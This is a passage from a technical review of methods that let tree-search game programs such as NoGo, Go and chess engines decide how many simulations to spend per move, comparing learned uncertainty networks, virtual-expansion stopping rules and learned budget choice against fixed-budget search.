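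Lan and colleagues' method, Dynamic Simulation MCTS, runs a check before the search and at a few points during it. Each check produces a number u between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the state still has the uncertainty label U(s,n) = 1. If u is below a threshold, the program plays its current best move. Otherwise, it searches until the next checkpoint. They tried getting u from the policy prior, from a network that takes only the state as input, and from a network that also takes search statistics.

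### The prior as a measure of confidence

The policy prior costs nothing extra, because the program needs it anyway. If the prior gives one move a probability of 0.99, the search will almost certainly end with that move. But neural networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies. Calibration corrects for this, and Lan and colleagues use a standard version with a temperature τ:

u = 1 − max over a of [ p(a|s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b|s)^(1/τ) ]

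When the temperature τ is 1, u is one minus the probability of the top move. A higher τ flattens the distribution and a lower τ sharpens it.

The experimenter can choose a new threshold for each temperature, so the temperature matters only if it changes how the states rank by apparent difficulty. It can do this only when some states have more than two legal moves. Suppose state X has two moves with priors of 0.60 and 0.40, and state Y has one move with a prior of 0.55 and nine with priors of 0.05 each.

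| Temperature | u in state X | u in state Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

At a temperature of 0.5, X looks harder because the formula mostly compares the top move with the runner-up. At 1 and 1.5, Y looks harder because its nine unlikely moves together carry more weight. Lan and colleagues tested these three temperatures and got their best result at 1, which leaves the prior unchanged, so calibration didn't help in their tests.

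The prior also guides the search meant to check it, so a confident mistake can survive the search. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure on unfamiliar boards, where a network can give almost no probability to sharp tactical replies that were rare in its training games. The paper's remedy is to disturb very narrow priors early in the search, but this can't help a program that relies on the prior and skips the search.

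### Two networks trained on the uncertainty label

To get training data, Lan and colleagues had their NoGo program play 20,000 games against itself with 800 simulations per move and random noise for variety. They then searched the positions again with 1,600 simulations and no noise, and computed U(s,n) for every n.

The state network learns to predict U(s,1), which is 1 if the search would ever prefer a move clearly worse than its final choice. It also learns to predict the search's final policy and the game's result, because this helps it extract useful information from the board. These two tasks have a tenth of the weight of the main one.

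The search-aware network receives the board and seven numbers for each possible move. One is the prior. Three describe the whole search so far: the move's share of the visits, its average value and the standard deviation of that value. The last three are the same statistics for the latest half of the simulations. The share of visits in the latest half is

2·πₙ(a) − πₙ/₂(a)

If move A had 70% of the visits after 80 simulations and has 50% after 160, it received only 30% of the latest 80. A may still have the most visits, but the search is shifting toward other moves.

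Lan and colleagues left n and the maximum budget out of the network's inputs so that a network trained at one point in the search would also work at others. As a result, its estimates don't account for how much search remains. When the maximum is 6,400 simulations, they are still based on what the network learned from searches of 1,600.

Most positions in the data were easy, and fewer than 10% needed more than 160 simulations. Before training the search-aware network, Lan and colleagues discarded about a third of the positions that were settled from the first simulation and sampled hard positions more often. The network received both the board and the search statistics in half of the training samples, only the board in a quarter, and only the statistics in a quarter, so that it would not rely too heavily on either.

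### When to check

A late check finds more settled states, but it saves fewer simulations in each. To choose the point at which to train the search-aware network, Lan and colleagues calculated the average budget that would result from a single check after n simulations. They assumed that the check never stops a hard state and recognises a share α of the easy ones. Their formula simplifies to

average budget = N_max − α · (N_max − n) · P(M(s) < n)

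where M(s) is the minimum simulation count. As an invented example, suppose the maximum is 1,600, and 75% of states have settled by simulation 40, 90% by 160 and 95% by 400. With a perfect predictor, a check at 40 saves 1,170 simulations on average, a check at 160 saves 1,296 and a check at 400 saves 1,140. The accuracy α multiplies the whole saving, so the best n is the same whatever α is. This let them choose n before they had a network, and they got 160.

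The calculation assumes that the network is equally accurate at every checkpoint. But it should be more accurate after 800 simulations than after 160, which favours a later check, and the match results support this.

### Why the thresholds are strict

Lan and colleagues report that all three predictors are more than 92% accurate. However, a predictor that classified every NoGo position as settled after 160 simulations would be right more than 90% of the time, and a program using it would play badly.

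The share of hard states that the predictor misses matters more. Suppose 10% of states are hard and a player makes 30 moves in a game. A predictor that misses 4% of hard states will stop the search early on at least one of them in about 11% of games, and one that misses 20% will do so in about 45%. Lan and colleagues therefore set thresholds at which the program keeps searching in more than 96% of the states that need it. They allow looser thresholds at later checkpoints, where the predictions are better.

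In the tests with large budgets, the threshold was 0.1 before the search and between 0.025 and 0.05 during it. The search-aware network's outputs are not literal probabilities, because its training data contained more hard states than real games do.

### Results in NoGo

The main tests used NoGo on a 9×9 board, with at least 2,048 games for each result. The opponent always used 1,600 simulations per move, which was also the adaptive program's maximum.

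| Stopping method | Average simulations | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone, τ = 1 | 925 | 48.6% | −10 |
| State network | 801 | 49% | −7 |
| State network, then search-aware network at 160 | 715 | 49.2% | −6 |
| State network, then search-aware network at 800 | 591 | 48.5% | −10 |
| The same, plus STOP | 555 | 48.5% | −10 |

The margin of error is about 15 Elo either way, so none of these scores is clearly different from 50%. The methods differ mainly in how much they search. A program that checks only at the start either plays at once or uses all 1,600 simulations, so the prior skipped the search on about 42% of moves and the state network skipped it on about half. A fixed budget of around 925 simulations scored about 42%, a loss of 56 Elo. Stopping at random was much weaker than a fixed budget with the same average, so the gain comes from choosing the right states.

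The prior worked badly when Lan and colleagues loosened its threshold to save more simulations. At the loosest setting, the program skipped the search whenever the top move's prior exceeded about 0.44. Below 40% of the full budget, this method was weaker than fixed search, while the state network still scored 43%. Lan and colleagues attribute the prior's weakness to errors in some critical states, after which extra search on later moves could not save the game.

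About three fifths of the saving in the last row is possible without a network. STOP, which ends a search once the second-ranked move can no longer overtake the first, let the ordinary program score more than 48% with 964 simulations instead of 1,600. The networks reduced the number to 555, which is 65% less than 1,600 but 42% less than the number needed with STOP.

Lan and colleagues then raised the maximum without retraining the networks. They ran the state network before every search, with a threshold of 0.1, and the first column shows when they ran the search-aware network.

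| Checks during the search | Average, maximum 4,000 | Score against fixed 1,600 | Average, maximum 6,400 | Score against fixed 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,226 | 62.9% | 3,914 | 48.0% |
| 160 | 1,922 | 59.7% | 3,341 | 44.1% |
| 800 | 1,584 | 61.4% | 2,815 | 46.1% |
| 800, 1,600 | 1,460 | 61.5% | 2,539 | 46.5% |
| 400, 800, 1,600 | 1,401 | 59.1% | 2,453 | 46.5% |
| 160, 400, 800, 1,600 | 1,351 | 54.8% | 2,364 | 44.7% |

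The 61.4% result, at nearly the same average budget as the opponent, was not just the luckiest of many settings, because the program that checked at both 800 and 1,600 simulations scored 61.5% with 9% fewer simulations than its opponent. At the higher maximum, a program with a fixed budget of 2,400 simulations scored only 34%.

The check at 160 simulations did more harm than good. Adding it to the other three saved only 50 simulations per move in the first test and weakened play by about 31 Elo. Every extra check is another chance to stop too soon, and 160 simulations are a small part of a search that may run to 4,000 or 6,400.

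### Results in Go and the meaning of "similar"

For 9×9 Go, Lan and colleagues trained new predictors for a larger playing network. They started each test game from an opening drawn at random from a public collection, so that the predictors would face positions unlike those in training. They set every threshold to 0.1 without tuning.

| Checks during the search | Share of 1,600 simulations used | Score | Share of 3,200 simulations used | Score |
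|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 47.9% | 82.0% | 47.3% |
| 160 | 67.6% | 46.4% | 67.1% | 44.4% |
| 800 | 71.1% | 48.0% | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| 160, 400, 800 | 59.4% | 45.3% | 58.0% | 44.9% |

The savings in Go are smaller than in NoGo, and the lack of threshold tuning probably doesn't fully explain why. With the same threshold of 0.1 and the same maximum, the state network alone saved 50% of the simulations in NoGo at a score of 49%, but only 21% in Go at a score of 47.9%. A looser threshold in Go would save more simulations but miss more hard states. The difference could come from the game or from the unfamiliar openings, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

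Lan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the NoGo program becomes 2.5 times faster with "a similar winning rate". The adaptive program is 24 Elo weaker than its opponent, which uses a fixed 6,400 simulations. At 81 Elo per doubling, a fixed program would lose the same 24 Elo if its budget fell from 6,400 to about 5,200. The adaptive program averages 2,453 simulations, so it is about 2.1 times as efficient as fixed search, although its opponent uses 2.6 times as many simulations.

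| Test | Reduction in simulations | Elo difference | Reduction at equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoGo, maximum 1,600, with STOP | 2.9 times | −10 | 2.6 times |
| NoGo, maximum 6,400 | 2.6 times | −24 | 2.1 times |
| 9×9 Go, maximum 1,600 | 1.7 times | −33 | 1.3 times |
| 9×9 Go, maximum 3,200 | 1.7 times | −36 | 1.3 times |

The claim is still well supported in NoGo after this correction. The Go figures are much less certain because they assume that doubling the budget adds as much Elo in Go as in NoGo, and Lan and colleagues did not report how smaller fixed budgets perform in Go. If doubling the budget in Go added only about 44 Elo, a program with a fixed budget of 950 simulations would play as well as the adaptive one, and the networks would save no simulations.

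### What the simulation count leaves out

Lan and colleagues measure speed by the number of simulations, which leaves out the time their extra networks take. In NoGo, these networks have the same depth as the playing network but 196 filters per layer instead of 128. Computation grows roughly with the square of the number of filters, so one check by an extra network takes about as much computation as 2.3 simulations. Two checks add less than 1% to an average search of 555 simulations, but they would add about 9% to a search of 50, the budget that Ye and colleagues used in Atari games. The checks may add more than this to the running time, because graphics processors are most efficient when they evaluate many positions at once, and the search has to wait while each check evaluates just one.

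Collecting the training data takes much more computation. If a NoGo game lasts about 60 moves, playing 20,000 games with an 800-simulation search and a second 1,600-simulation search at every move takes about 2.9 billion simulations. A program that saves 1,045 simulations per move must play about 2.8 million moves to make up for this, not counting the computation used to train the networks. This is worthwhile for a program that plays constantly, or for one whose users care only about its speed in matches. The labels also go out of date when the playing network improves.

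The NoGo results are somewhat biased upward because Lan and colleagues chose the state network's threshold of 0.1 after seeing how several values performed in NoGo matches. The tests with higher maximums are a better check, since the program still did well with the same threshold against a stronger opponent.

### Uncertainty in the value estimate

The search-aware network's inputs include the standard deviation of each move's value, which measures how much the value varies across simulations. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) uses value uncertainty as its main signal for choosing where in the tree to search. It gives the example of two moves whose estimated values are uncertain by ±10 and ±2. The search should explore the first much more, even if its estimate is low, because that estimate may well be wrong.

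*Learning When to Plan* (Monge Pimentel, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, used uncertainty to set the number of simulations. The program first runs a fixed number of warm-up simulations. A small second network then uses five numbers to set how many simulations to add: the playing network's uncertainty, the tree's uncertainty, the average reward in the simulations so far, how often they ended in a loss, and how evenly the visits are spread over the moves.

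To measure the first of these, the playing network predicts a whole distribution of results, described by 20 quantiles, instead of a single value. Two more copies of the network with different starting weights make the same prediction. The uncertainty is half the average squared difference between them:

uncertainty = ½ · average over i of (yᵢ − zᵢ)²

where yᵢ and zᵢ are the two copies' values for quantile i. If they differ by 0.1 at every quantile, the uncertainty is 0.005. The copies should agree on familiar states even if the outcome depends on luck, so the measure is meant to capture only what the network has yet to learn.

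The tree's uncertainty measures how much of the tree is still unexplored. A new leaf has an uncertainty of 1 and a finished game has an uncertainty of 0. Each state above them has the average uncertainty of its moves, weighted by visits. Suppose one move has 6 visits and an uncertainty of 0.5, another has 3 visits and an uncertainty of 0, and an untried move counts as one visit with an uncertainty of 1. The state's uncertainty is then (3 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.4.

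The second network learns from a reward for each choice of budget:

reward = (average reward over all simulations − average reward over the warm-up) / (added simulations / maximum)

This is a poor measure of the value of computation. If the extra simulations show that the leading move is a blunder, their average reward falls, and the second network gets a penalty for a search that may have saved the game. The penalty also shrinks as the number of added simulations grows. With a maximum of 50 simulations and a fall of 0.1, adding 5 gives the second network a reward of −1, and adding 25 gives it −0.2. If the second network predicts a fall, it can therefore reduce its penalty by searching longer, whether or not this could change the move.

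Monge Pimentel tested the program on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, and on four simplified Atari games, training it from scratch each time. With fewer simulations than fixed-budget AlphaZero, it earned about as much reward in CartPole and Space Invaders and slightly less in Asterix. The thesis gives conflicting results for Breakout, with the adaptive program ahead of both fixed-budget versions in one passage and slightly behind one of them in another. In Seaquest, the hardest game, it settled at around 50 simulations instead of 60.

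The uncertainty estimates made the program much slower when its budget was fixed. With the adaptive budget, it saved enough simulations to finish sooner than ordinary AlphaZero in Breakout and Space Invaders, the two games for which the thesis compares running times. Some other experiments took slightly longer, according to the thesis's conclusion.

These results don't show that the program found the hard states. Monge Pimentel compared it with AlphaZero at the full budget, so a smaller fixed budget might have done just as well. This seems likely in Seaquest, where, according to the thesis, ordinary AlphaZero became much weaker only when its budget fell below about 50 simulations. The main measure of efficiency, reward per simulation, can also favour a weaker program. For example, a program that earns 60 points with 25 simulations scores higher on this measure than one that earns 100 points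 with 50.

Monge Pimentel also found problems with both signals. The network's uncertainty tended to rise as a game went on, and the tree's uncertainty doesn't change until the search reaches the end of a game, so it provides little information in the early moves. The experiments don't show how well the program would choose its budget without them.

### Later uses of learned difficulty

Several later programs use similar predictions for other purposes. *Discovering Lattice Reduction Strategies via Self-Play* (2026) applies tree search to a mathematical problem about grids of points. When the policy prior is confident, its program extends the tree by several steps in a single simulation, so it passes quickly through forced sequences and concentrates its computation on real choices. The confidence determines how deep each simulation goes, but not how many simulations the program runs.

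*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* does set the number, using a prediction of how long a person would think about the position. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives the rule as

simulations = c · predicted thinking time

rounded down, where c is a constant. The purpose is to play like a human, so copying human thinking times makes sense even where they are inefficient. As a guide to where search helps, they are probably weak, because the benefit of thinking explained only a little of the variation in Russek and colleagues' data.

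Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go*, go further by trying to replace search with a separate confidence output that suppresses doubtful moves. They report 30% fewer blunders in the endgame, but no matches against a program with a fixed search budget. Their pretraining procedure teaches the network to predict the moves in recorded games, which is not the same as predicting when its own choice is wrong.

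*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best later support for Lan and colleagues' starting point. In 62% of positions, search left the network's first choice unchanged. When deeper search changed the move, the new one was among the top three runners-up 79% of the time. About 8% of all positions therefore end with a move from further down the list, and a rule based on the prior is most likely to fail in those positions. Cheng and colleagues use uncertainty to select positions from which to play extra training games. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* likewise trains a network to find states where the program's evaluation differs most from the final result, and starts new games from them.

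In a thesis, Monge Pimentel criticises Dynamic Simulation MCTS for needing separately trained networks and hand-set thresholds, and for being sensitive to the maximum budget, but did not run the method. The NoGo networks, however, worked reasonably well at four times the maximum budget they were trained on. Ye and colleagues object that the extra networks need input features designed for board games. They later compared the method directly with their own rule, which needs no extra network.

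## Stopping when the search's preferences have settled

A program can also judge how hard a position is from the search itself. If the latest simulations have barely changed how the visits divide among the moves, more simulations may not change much either. The program can compare its current results with those from earlier in the same search and stop when the two are close. This method needs no extra network or labelled positions, so nothing else has to be retrained when the playing network improves. Ye and colleagues built Virtual MCTS on this idea in 2022.

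### Virtual expansion

MCTS explores more widely at first, so the visit distributions after k/2 and k simulations aren't directly comparable. Virtual expansion removes this effect by extending both distributions to the full budget N. The program takes the averages and visit counts it has after k simulations and hands out the remaining N − k visits with the usual PUCT formula. It doesn't visit any new positions or run the network, and the average value of each move stays frozen. Only the counts change. The result, π̂ₖ, is the distribution the search would end with if it learned nothing more. The program stops when

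k ≥ rN and Σₐ | π̂ₖ(a) − π̂ₖ/₂(a) | < ε

Here r is the share of the budget that every search must use, and ε is the tolerance. Ye and colleagues set r to 0.2 and ε to 0.1. After stopping, the program plays the move with the most visits in π̂ₖ, which may differ from the move with the most real visits.

In an invented example, a program has a budget of 200 simulations, an exploration constant of 1.25, and three moves with priors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. It compares its results after 40 simulations with those after 80.

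| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits after 40 simulations | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Average value | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Visits projected to 200 | 143 | 34 | 23 |
| Visits after 80 simulations | 50 | 18 | 12 |
| Average value | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Visits projected to 200 | 148 | 31 | 21 |

In the projection from 40 simulations, the PUCT scores start at 0.455 for A, 0.443 for B and 0.451 for C. The first virtual visit goes to A, which lowers A's score, and the second goes to C. After 160 virtual visits, the counts are 143 for A, 34 for B and 23 for C.

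A's share of the real visits rose from 50% to 62.5%. The two real distributions are 0.25 apart, so comparing them directly would keep the search going. Virtual MCTS stops because it compares the projected distributions, which are only 0.05 apart.

Now suppose that the search found a strong reply to A between simulations 40 and 80. After 80 simulations, A, B and C have 40, 24 and 16 visits, with averages of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.10. The real shares are the same as after 40 simulations, so comparing them directly gives a distance of zero and the search would stop. The projection gives 74 visits to A, 91 to B and 35 to C, which is 0.69 away from the earlier projection, so the search continues. Virtual expansion can detect a change in the averages before the visit counts reflect it.

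The test takes little time if the program runs it only occasionally. In Go, Ye and colleagues' full search took 0.24 seconds per move, or 1.6 milliseconds per simulation. A test of 120 virtual visits took 3 milliseconds, about as long as two simulations. Their pseudocode runs the test after every simulation, which would make an average search nearly three times as long. The adaptive program took 0.12 seconds per move, about as long as its simulations alone would take, so it probably ran the test less often.

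### What the error bound covers

Ye and colleagues prove that if the search passes the test, the projected distribution is close to the one a full search would have produced. For a large enough N,

Σₐ | π_N(a) − π̂ₖ(a) | < 3ε with probability above 1 − (e·δ·|A| / 50N²) · (1 + 4/r²)

where |A| is the number of moves, e is about 2.718, and δ is a confidence parameter between 0 and 1. For 9×9 Go with N = 150 and r = 0.2, the chance of failure comes out below 2%.

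Even when the guarantee holds, the choice of move can still change. With ε at 0.1, the distributions may differ by up to 0.3, which is enough to shift 15% of the visits from one move to another. A move that leads the runner-up by 60% of the visits to 35% could end up behind it, 46% to 49%.

The proof also assumes that each simulation of a move is an independent sample with a fixed mean, and that the search has tried every move by simulation rN. In the Go experiments, rN is 30, but an empty 9×9 board has 82 possible moves, including a pass. The theorem therefore does not apply to these experiments, at least in the opening.

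A move's mean value isn't fixed while the tree grows. Suppose the first 50 simulations of a move average +0.40, then the search finds the refutation and the next 50 average −0.60. If the samples were independent with a fixed mean, a gap that large would be at least five standard errors, but in a tree search it is a normal result of finding a refutation. The samples also aren't independent, because the network tends to make the same error in similar positions.

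Another weakness of the theorem is that its proof doesn't need the stopping test. The proof assumes that once the averages are close enough to the true values, the projected distribution is within ε of the distribution that the true values would give. With fixed means and a large enough N, the averages are very likely to be that close by simulation rN in every state, whether or not the search passes the test. Where the theorem applies, a program could therefore safely stop every search at the minimum. This means the theorem can't explain how the test distinguishes hard states from easy ones, and the case for the test depends on experiments.

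### Results in 9×9 Go

The match results against GNU Go include Ye and colleagues' own version of Dynamic Simulation MCTS, the method with trained uncertainty networks. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Program | Average simulations | Win rate | Elo compared with full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 150 | 75% | 0 |
| Virtual MCTS | 76 | 71% | −35 |
| Dynamic Simulation MCTS | 97 | 60% | −120 |

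Virtual MCTS won more games than Dynamic Simulation MCTS with fewer simulations, and over three training runs of 200 games each, an 11-point gap is unlikely to be chance. But the comparison may understate how well Dynamic Simulation MCTS can perform. Ye and colleagues ran its checks at 30, 75 and 120 simulations with a threshold of 0.1 each time. Lan and colleagues used stricter thresholds during the search in their main NoGo tests, and their best results came from checks at 800 simulations or later. In their 9×9 Go tests with budgets of 1,600 and 3,200 simulations, the method lost at most about 40 Elo.

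After stopping, Dynamic Simulation MCTS chooses its move using the real visit counts, while Virtual MCTS uses the projected ones. Ye and colleagues attribute their better result to the projection. This is supported by their ablation, in which they stopped every search after 30 simulations and filled in the other 120 visits in three ways.

| How the program fills in the remaining visits | Win rate |
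|---|---|
| Virtual expansion | 32% |
| Not at all | 17% |
| All to the leading move | 3% |

Virtual expansion added about 145 Elo here even though every search had the same length, so a fixed-budget program could benefit from it too. Part of Virtual MCTS's advantage over plain search with fewer simulations must therefore come from virtual expansion. Isolating the effect of the stopping rule would require playing Virtual MCTS against a fixed budget of 76 simulations followed by virtual expansion, but Ye and colleagues' baseline is plain MCTS.

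The 3% result has a different cause. That version gives all the remaining visits to the leading move, which cannot change which move leads, so in a match it plays the same move as the version that adds no visits. If the gap between 17% and 3% is real, it must come from training. The network learns to imitate the visit distribution, and training on this version's distribution makes it far too confident in one move.

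Training affects the main comparison too. Ye and colleagues plot winning rate against speed and find that Virtual MCTS does better than fixed search. They trained a separate network for each fixed budget, but all the points for Virtual MCTS come from networks trained with a limit of 150 simulations. A fixed-search program with a small budget therefore searches less and also uses a network that learned from shorter searches.

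Another test used the same pretrained network for every version. Full search won 82.0% of its games with 150 simulations, and Virtual MCTS won 81.5% with 96. When Ye and colleagues measured the distance by squared differences instead of absolute ones, the win rate was 79.8% with 97 simulations. These gaps are too small to rank the versions unless each played thousands of games. Ye and colleagues did not test a fixed budget of 96 simulations with the same network, which would have been the natural baseline.

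### Can the larger-budget results be told apart?

Virtual MCTS scored 85.0% with an average of 431 simulations, compared with 84.5% for a fixed budget of 400 and 84.9% for a fixed budget of 600. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method beats even the larger fixed budget.

These scores are too close to support a ranking. Half a point at this level is about 7 Elo, and distinguishing a difference that small from chance would take about 40,000 games per program. The paper gives no error bars for this test. It uses 200 games per evaluation elsewhere, but it must have used a different number here, because 84.9% isn't a possible score over 200 games without draws. With 1,000 games per program, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of 1.6 points, about three times the gap between 85.0% and 84.5%.

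### Results in Atari games

In the Atari tests the full budget was 50 simulations and the minimum was 10. Ye and colleagues trained each version three times.

| Game | Fixed 50 | Fixed 30 | Fixed 10 | Virtual MCTS | Its average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.7 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 13.3 |
| Breakout | 410.7 | 370.9 | 303.9 | 372.8 | 15.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,160 | 775 | 555 | 970 | 14.3 |
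| Hero | 9,992 | 9,241 | 4,437 | 8,928 | 15.0 |
| Qbert | 14,496 | 10,430 | 8,150 | 11,477 | 16.3 |

Ye and colleagues' description of Virtual MCTS as comparable to full search is fair for Pong, but the method scored 9% lower than full search in Breakout, 11% lower in Hero, 16% lower in Seaquest and 21% lower in Qbert. The loss in Qbert is several times what variation between training runs would explain. In Hero and Seaquest, scores varied so much between runs that the true loss could be much larger or zero.

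Virtual MCTS compares more favourably with search at 30 simulations, scoring higher in four of the five games with about half the simulations, though the margin in Breakout is negligible.

The averages are close to the minimum of 10, so most searches must have stopped early. At most about 8% of searches in Pong and 16% in Qbert could have run to the full 50. A fixed budget of 10 did far worse than Virtual MCTS in every game, so a few extra simulations per move, together with virtual expansion, made a large difference. How much each contributed is unknown, because no experiment tested a fixed 15 simulations with virtual expansion.

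### Leela's rule

Leela Chess Zero's developers had put a simpler version of the idea into their program by 2019. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 options*, last updated in December of that year, the search ends unless the latest 100 simulations have brought at least a minimum average gain each. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here between the visit distributions before and after those simulations:

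gain per simulation = (1/100) · Σₐ p_old(a) · ln( p_old(a) / p_new(a) )

The developers used the rule in training but turned it off by default by setting the minimum to zero. Chess programmers in the March 2019 forum thread *Lc0 51010* quote a minimum of 0.000008 and a cap of 10,000 visits, with an average of about 800.

Suppose two moves have 70% and 30% of the visits after 800 simulations. If the shares are 71% and 29% after 900, the gain is 0.0000024 per simulation and the search stops. If they are 72% and 28%, the gain is 0.0000098 and the search continues.

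Unlike Virtual MCTS, this rule compares real visits over a window of constant length. A hundred simulations can shift the shares a lot in a short search but only slightly in a long one, so the minimum gets harder to reach as the search goes on, and long searches end partly because of their length. With a 70–30 split between two moves, for example, the search would stop by about 3,700 simulations even if all of the latest hundred had gone to the runner-up.

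The minimum also needs regular adjustment. One participant in the thread says that the average would otherwise fall below 800 during training, probably because a better network leaves less for the search to change. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) reports that the first test run with this rule was the only one in its series to gain strength over the baseline. But the developers had also changed how the network represents moves, how it predicts results and how the search values unvisited moves, so the gain can't be credited to the stopping rule.

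The newer list in Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* omits this setting, though it notes that self-play has its own options. For ordinary play, it lists the rule that stops the search once no other move can overtake the leading move. The default factor of 1.33 corresponds roughly to p = 0.75 in Baier and Winands' STOP rule, so the program takes a small risk of stopping too soon.

### Settled on a mistake

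Both rules measure whether the search is still changing, but a search can settle on the wrong move. In the trap state described earlier, a low prior keeps the search away from the right move for hundreds of simulations. Virtual expansion doesn't help, because it uses the same prior and the same frozen values. Virtual visits may go to the neglected move, but they can't improve the estimate of its value, so the two projections agree and the program stops.

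Something similar happens when the program examines the right move but misjudges it. In Haque and colleagues' chess endgame, the search preferred a drawing move for about 12,000 simulations, and it would have looked settled for much of that time.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, made this objection precise. They studied robots and simulated agents that plan with a learned world model, a network that predicts the result of a series of actions. Their main planner uses repeated sampling rather than MCTS. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance from the goal, and draws new samples around those. After up to 30 rounds, it carries out the first few actions and plans again.

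Planning stops when the predicted cost of the 30 best sequences, smoothed over rounds, has fallen by less than 1% in each of two successive rounds. Like the two rules for MCTS, this rule compares the search's current results only with its own earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can be safe in general. They construct two tasks in which the predicted cost follows exactly the same course while the real chance of success does not. For example:

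| Planning stops | Success in task X | Success in task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Between rounds 5 and 14 | 80% | 40% |
| At round 15 or later | 50% | 80% |

A rule that uses only the predicted cost must stop at the same round in both tasks. It loses 40 points in Y if it stops before round 15, and 30 points in X if it stops later. Choosing at random helps a little. A rule that stops in the middle range with probability 3/7 and otherwise continues past it loses about 17 points on average in either task, and no rule can guarantee a smaller loss in both.

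A simpler version of this argument applies to MCTS. Suppose an easy state and a trap state have identical visits and values for the first 500 simulations, and the refutation appears only after that. Any stopping rule based only on those numbers must either stop in both states and fall into the trap, or continue in both and waste simulations on the easy one.

### When planning longer makes things worse

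The proof assumes identical traces, but Zhang and colleagues found none in their experiments. They also found tasks where the predicted cost was a poor guide to success. The table compares their rule with the best fixed number of rounds they tried.

| Task | Best fixed success | Rounds | Success with the rule | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 90.0% | 30 | 88.0% | 22.0 |
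| PushT (pushing an object) | 88.4% | 30 | 87.2% | 28.3 |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 72.0% | 30 | 74.7% | 22.3 |
| Cube (handling a cube) | 67.3% | 10 | 63.3% | 28.1 |
| Wall (second planner) | 57.6% | 11 | 36.4% | 29.0 |

On the first three tasks, the rule cut the number of rounds by 6% to 27% with little change in success. Each figure comes from only 150 to 250 attempts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. A simpler version that tracked only the best sequence stopped after about 9 rounds in TwoRoom and Reacher with similar success, which suggests that much of the planning there was unnecessary.

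The rule fails most clearly in Wall, where success peaked after 11 rounds and fell to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner was finding action sequences that scored well only because the model's predictions for them were wrong. Because the predicted cost was still falling, the rule let nearly every search run to the end. In Cube, planning also continued well past the best point, although the loss of 4 points there is within the noise.

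Zhang and colleagues then tried to detect the problem by measuring disagreement among several predictions of the same action sequence. A guard that stopped planning when disagreement rose 15% above its lowest level gave 68.7% success in Cube, compared with 67.0% without a guard and 71.3% with a fixed 10 rounds. A looser guard, which allowed a 30% rise, cut success in PushT to 69.3%, from at least 92% without a guard on the same starting positions. Four other detectors also failed to distinguish Cube from the tasks where longer planning did no harm.

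Programs for Go and chess know the exact rules, so they can predict exactly which position a move leads to, but they can misjudge how good that position is. A long search tends to find positions that the network overrates. In Husna and Müller's tests of KataGo, success on hard puzzles first rose and then fell as the budget grew, which looks much like the Wall results.

### Replies to the objection

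A fixed search also settles on mistakes, so stopping early weakens play only if the rest of the budget would have corrected the move. If the search wouldn't try the refuting move until simulation 350, a program with a limit of 150 plays the losing move whether or not it stops at 76. This defense of early stopping is good for small budgets, such as those in Ye and colleagues' main tests, but much weaker at 1,600 simulations, where the full search would have found the refutation.

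They can also reply that match results already include the harm from stopping too soon. If Virtual MCTS often settled on blunders, it could not have won 71% of its games with half the simulations. But its opponent was GNU Go, which is far weaker than the best modern programs and may fail to exploit many mistakes. A match between Virtual MCTS and its own full search would be a harder test.

A larger minimum budget gives the search more time to find a refutation. Ye and colleagues found that strength dropped when they lowered r from 0.2 to 0.1 but changed little when they raised it above 0.2. The minimum helps only if the search finds the refutation within that budget, and raising it reduces the number of simulations saved.

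Zhang and colleagues' proof concerns the worst case, and the pairs of states it relies on may be rare in real games. Researchers could measure this by continuing each search to the full budget after the rule would have stopped it, then recording how often the move changes and how much worse the earlier move is. Ye and colleagues instead show maps of the visits in selected positions from two games, both of which their program won. The maps closely match those of the full search, but a few positions are too small a sample to reveal an error that happens once in a hundred moves.

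The proof also does not exclude stopping rules that use information from outside the search. Two states with identical visit counts may have quite different board positions, and a network trained on the results of full searches could learn which kinds of position tend to contain a refutation that the search has not yet found. Lan and colleagues' networks receive the board for this reason. Combining them with virtual expansion would be straightforward, since the networks estimate what the search has yet to find and virtual expansion makes better use of what it has already found.

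## Learned budget choice when thinking takes time

Every stopping rule described so far has a threshold, which its designer usually sets by trying several values in matches. A program can instead learn how long to plan from the results of its games. It chooses a budget, plays on, and becomes more likely to choose that budget in similar states if the outcome was better than expected. This method needs no reference search or labels for hard states. The outcome also reflects what happens in the game while the program is planning, which those labels leave out.

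### Planning at a set price

Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained a program of this kind to steer a spaceship. The ship can fire its thrusters only once and must reach a target 11 time steps later, while up to five planets pull on it. One network proposes a thrust, and a model predicts where the ship would end up. Another network, the manager, then decides whether to fire or to test another thrust, up to a limit of ten tests. Training minimises

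total cost = loss from missing the target + τ · number of tests

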